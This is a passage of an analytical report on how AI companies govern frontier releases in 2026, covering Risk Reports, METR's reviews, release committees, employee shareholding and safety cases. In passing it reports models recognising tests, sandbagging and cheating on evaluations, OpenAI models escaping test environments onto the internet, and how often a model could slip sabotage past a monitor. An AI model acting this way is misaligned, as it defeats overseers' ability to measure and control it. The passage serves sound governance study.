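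In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, or by any weaker model, was very low. METR reviewed the argument using unpublished material. In May, METR (2026) explained that it had published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but a company whose policy required the outside reviewer to be satisfied could not go ahead on such a report.

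Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, again said that the risk was low and its models had not met the threshold. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products. According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident in this judgement than before because its tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement in the models. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had rewritten its threshold definitions in more detail, and that it sometimes conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

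METR published its own measurement on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

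METR's estimate and Anthropic's August statement could both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they used different comparisons. METR compared the present with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with a hypothetical present in which its researchers had no AI. Suppose the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, with AI adding 0.7 and extra computers and staff adding 0.3. Without AI the speed would be 1.3, so AI has made research about 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast. If AI had already contributed 0.2 in the earlier period, the speed without it would be 1.1 and the ratio about 1.8. Small changes in these assumptions would determine whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

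On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's work had pointed towards the same result, but Anthropic did not accept that the August report had been wrong about the models it had then. Relying on expectations is more cautious than waiting for proof, but expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

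The public documents don't show whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Five days is a short time to reconsider, but Anthropic had probably seen the findings earlier, since it decided what to redact. The type of document may also have mattered. Investors can sue over a misleading statement in a share filing, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to avoid a claim that a respected evaluator had just disputed.

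Each company writes its own thresholds, so other companies' thresholds are of little help in judging who was right. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). In August the company had said it did not need to slow down.

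Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes the change to the speed of progress, with AI overtaking people in one field after another. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thinks companies must now slow down enough to handle the risks. He also wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and that limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI.

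The pause could be costly for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and had to show investors that it was growing. But it may have hurt the company less than it seems if Amodei is right that talented people choose to work for a responsible company and its rivals then copy it.

Pausing general release does not by itself address the danger behind the threshold Anthropic had met three weeks earlier, because that danger comes mainly from the models its own researchers use. They can still use a model the company never sells.

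## Which committee practices would carry over to frontier models

Universities, banks and hospitals have already tried most of the practices that AI companies are considering. Whether a practice would work for a frontier model depends on whether the conditions that made it work or fail before also exist at an AI company.

### How frontier models differ

A research board protects volunteers who have read a consent form, and a bank's committee mainly protects the bank. A frontier model could harm people who have never used it, for example if it helped someone shut down a hospital. Under the Common Rule, research boards should not count long-range effects among a study's risks, so an AI company that copied the rule would leave out most of the harm it should worry about.

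Some AI releases are also permanent, because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

AI companies make release decisions far more often than hospitals buy new kinds of machines. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint reports in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a 2026 memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter.

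Rivals also matter more to AI companies than to universities. If a company refuses to release a model, its customers may switch to a rival's model that is just as dangerous, whereas a dangerous study refused by one university is unlikely to be run by another the following week.

Finally, a hip implant behaves the same way whether or not surgeons are studying it, but an AI model may recognise a test. It could then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model behaves safely in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, so by the 3/*n* rule it should misbehave in at most 3 percent of similar cases, rather than the 0.3 percent that all 1,000 tests would imply. Cheating causes a related problem. When METR (2026) tried to measure how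 well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating.

### A committee that can refuse

An American ethics board can enforce a refusal because federal rules back it, whereas most hospital committees only advise. An AI company can give its release committee a veto but can later revoke that power.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a company could have a board review its releases much as an IRB reviews studies, except that the board would consider all risks, not just those to research subjects. The board might be able to veto or delay a launch. The paper also warns that other teams might check less carefully if they relied on the board.

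Two examples show how weak a board can be. Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced in 2022 that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools, without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. If members can't refuse a plan, resigning may be their strongest response, and that leaves the company with no board to consult about the next plan.

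OpenAI has moved towards a veto, though only for training. Under guidelines from September 2026, senior leaders must review the safety argument for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and any one of them can stop the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when the article was written.

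In the earlier model, each reviewer passes 90 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of unsound ones. Three independent reviewers with a veto each would let through only 0.8 percent of unsound training runs, but would also block about 27 percent of sound ones. OpenAI's three executives work for the same chief executive and read the same file, so their judgements are not independent and the real protection is probably much smaller. Still, it is odd that one executive can stop a training run when, under the 2025 framework, the whole Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release.

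Competition is the best argument against giving a committee a veto, because a refusal may achieve nothing if a rival releases a similar model. The argument is most convincing for misuse, since an attacker who can't use one company's model may turn to another's. It is much less convincing for accidents. If two companies each run a 2 percent risk that a model escapes and does serious damage, the chance of at least one such accident is about 4 percent. If one company refuses, that chance roughly halves even if the other goes ahead.

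Frequent releases also reduce the loss from refusing a model. When OpenAI dropped the GPT-6.1 Astra model planned for October, customers had its successor in November. A committee that needlessly refuses one faulty version therefore loses little, and by the signer's threshold formula it should refuse at a lower probability of harm. This doesn't hold if every later version has the same fault, because the committee would then have to refuse them all.

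### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

The record of commercial ethics boards suggests that being paid by the applicant can corrupt a review, but does not always do so. Independence seems to help most when the applicant can't go to a friendlier reviewer, and when the reviewer can get evidence that the applicant did not select.

AI companies don't fully meet either condition. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement and, as with GPT-5, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its text. OpenAI did give METR useful access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails.

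Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund objected in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would otherwise be "grading its own homework". The Long-Term Benefit Trust later gained the right to ask for an external review, which partly answers their objection, provided the trust uses it.

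Companies can also make some of their own staff more independent. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, and they remain responsible for its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board of directors instead of management.

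The model depends on keeping these groups apart. In 2026, according to aidatumpoint, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, who reported to the chief research officer. This may help safety staff learn about problems early, but it gives the builders and the people who challenge them the same boss. Internal auditors would be useful here because their reports would not have to go through the vice-president.

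Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. He acknowledges that management can capture auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the individual auditors can spot bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds a security problem, because auditors may need sensitive technical material that few people are supposed to see.

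A team of six took three months to review one Google DeepMind safety argument in 2026. That is longer than the gap between many releases, so companies could reasonably object that outsiders are too slow. But the reviewers worked only about one day a week. Working full-time, they could have finished in about three weeks, if they could have divided the work as easily. A company could also bring reviewers in during training so that they already knew the model when it was ready.

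Outside reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked information or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the company was still developing its rules for such contacts at the time, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute, but even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, employees who don't know which contacts are allowed will probably tell an assessor less.

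### Employees who own shares

Many employees of AI companies own shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to go public. This gives the staff who review a model a personal stake in its launch.

Owning shares doesn't necessarily make a reviewer reckless, because she loses money if a release goes badly. To apply the signer's threshold formula, *c*/(*c* + *h*), suppose that a successful launch would raise the share price by 5 percent and a catastrophe would make the shares worthless. The number of shares she owns doesn't affect the threshold, because it multiplies both losses by the same factor.

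The table gives all losses as a percentage of the company's value. The figures for society are based on the assumptions that customers gain as much from the model as shareholders do and that a catastrophe does damage equal to 20 times that value.

| Whose losses | Needless refusal (*c*) | Harmful approval (*h*) | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who keeps all her shares | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
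| The same employee, if she will have sold half before the harm appears | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| The same employee, if a refusal just before a public share sale would also cut the price by 10 percent | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| Society | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Making employees keep their shares longer would help, but even the most patient shareholder in this example accepts almost ten times as much risk as society should. She can't lose more than the value of her shares, however much damage the model does to other people.

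There is evidence of pressure to launch. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

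Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In November, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race first, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which summarises a report by Axios. Anthropic paused general releases four days later.

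None of this shows that shares were the reason, since executives may also hurry because they fear a rival or believe the product will do good. Many employees have acted against their apparent financial interest. For example, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues.

The threat of resignations can make a company more careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused training in August. But actual resignations may make a committee less careful, even if none of the remaining members change their minds. Suppose a committee decides by majority vote, and its five members would reject a technology once the chance of harm reached 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent respectively. The committee would reject it at 5 percent. If the two most cautious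 members resigned, the remaining three would reject it only at 10 percent.

OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to change incentives by holding the senior leader of each training run responsible, in performance reviews, for the run's safety argument and the response to any incident. This could work well if the company judges how carefully the leader dealt with doubts, but if it only counts incidents, the leader has a reason to classify fewer things as incidents. A simpler step would be to give a release veto to at least one qualified person who owns no shares in the company. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board likewise own no shares in it.

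### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

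A very small safety case for letting employees use a new model might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Employees can use the model for programming without it secretly damaging the company's code |
| Argument | A monitor checks every change the model makes, and staff switch the model off as soon as the monitor catches a damaging one |
| Evidence | Testers planted 200 damaging changes, and the monitor caught 190 |
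| Remaining doubt | The model may hide damage better than the testers did |

The written argument lets a reviewer see that safety also depends on switching the model off, which a ticked "monitor tested" box on a checklist would not show. The monitor misses 5 percent of damaging changes. If staff switch the model off at the first alert, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting any damage through, because its first attempt has to go undetected. If they ignore the alerts and the model makes 20 attempts, the chance is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The evidence covers only the monitor, so the reviewer should also ask for proof that the off switch works. OpenAI's off switch did not work when a model got onto the internet in September 2026.

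Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need some awareness of its own situation to do this, and would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. Gemini did poorly on tests of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six outsiders. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit but found large gaps. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained which employees would use the model. It also had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, so the poor results could have come from a capable model hiding its ability.

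The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could do the same, but they show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change.

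It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research. The reviewers found these problems with very little help from the company. They could do so only because it had published its reasoning, which gave them much more to test than a completed checklist would have.

Critics worry that a safety case encourages the people writing it to look for evidence that they are right. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that justifies what the company already wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies are especially at risk because they tend to build the argument around tests just before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and not just because it didn't crash in testing. They also cite the AI safety researcher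 Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Aviation is a fair comparison, but AI developers can't yet fully copy its approach to safety, because nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually explain how a part will fail. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity that comes with each new level of capability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

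OpenAI's September guidelines address both criticisms. They apply before and during training as well as at release, and the safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk separately and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Auditors must have enough access to check the safety case. If anyone finds a new problem that could undermine it, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately begin its procedure for pausing the affected runs.

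The dissenting report is probably the best idea in the guidelines. At Johns Hopkins, someone assigned to write one might have found the old warnings about hexamethonium. But the report's author is still a colleague of the people she criticises, and may need their support for a promotion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went further and tried to show that the system was not safe. An outside reviewer could do that with less risk to their career.

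A good document also doesn't guarantee that the person signing it understands it, particularly if an AI model helped to write it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers state in writing what they do and don't understand. They would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. A chief executive may not have time to be tested on all five abilities, but answering questions about the weakest claim for five minutes would be a reasonable condition for signing.

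### Limits set before a release

Starting small with set limits worked better in drug trials than at JPMorgan, where managers could change the limits themselves. A staged release helps only if the harm can appear at small scale and the organisation can still stop it.

AI companies can meet these conditions for some dangers. OpenAI popularised staged release in 2019, when it published smaller versions of GPT-2 before the largest one. A limited release can reveal that a model ignores instructions or damages files. It also partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, because real work doesn't look like a test. But limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of victims, since a model with only 1,000 users could still help one of them attack a million people. And if the company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model later.

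Limits set in advance can also give a company a reason not to conclude that it has reached them. Anthropic's old policy would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause if the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the company later acknowledged that this discouraged it from declaring that a model had done so.

Anthropic responded by changing the policy. The next threshold for automated research had been a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Version 3 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic no longer promises to explain, on reaching the lower threshold, how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

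Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused under the old policy, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections. This is a reasonable defence of admitting that a limit is unrealistic, but it doesn't explain why the people whose work it restrains should be the ones to change it.

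A fixed limit can turn out to be wrong, and a company that could never change one would make some bad decisions. The company could let its board or an outside body approve changes, and apply them only to models that have not started training. The team about to exceed a limit would then be unable to change it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, which is a good safeguard because nobody has to be brave enough to order the stop.

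### A record of past decisions

Research boards rely heavily on their members' memories of earlier cases. The few searchable archives of past decisions are meant to make boards' decisions more consistent. An archive is useful only if it has enough comparable cases and people are willing to write down their real reasons.

AI companies will soon have enough cases. A company that makes a release decision every six weeks makes almost nine a year, while a hospital might take ten years to review nine surgical robots. The AI cases are also comparable, since each model usually replaces an earlier one that the committee has already judged.

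The reasons for release decisions are harder to get. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company decided to go ahead with its models. No other frontier company did this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026. Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with much of its staff. However, no frontier company seems to have a public, searchable archive of its release decisions that includes the doubts and refusals.

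A company's lawyers would have good reason to oppose a written record of committee members' risk estimates. If a member writes that a model has a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, and it does, the victims' lawyers will want that document. If the company has sold shares to the public, investors might want it too. Members who know this may write less, or write only what would look good in court. A company could limit the problem by keeping the full record internal, open to the board and outside auditors, and publishing a summary later.

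A committee also risks letting each approval become the standard for the next. Suppose it accepts a monitor that misses 5 percent of dangerous actions, then approves each new model if its monitor's miss rate is at most 1.2 times that of the previous one. After eight more releases, the monitor could miss about 21 percent (5 × 1.2⁸), and every decision would have a recent precedent. The record should therefore compare each model with the first one the committee approved, as well as with the one before it.

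The most useful entries would be members' predictions, such as how likely the monitors are to miss serious misbehaviour in the next two months. The company would have nine releases a year to check them against, and would begin to learn whose doubts to take seriously.
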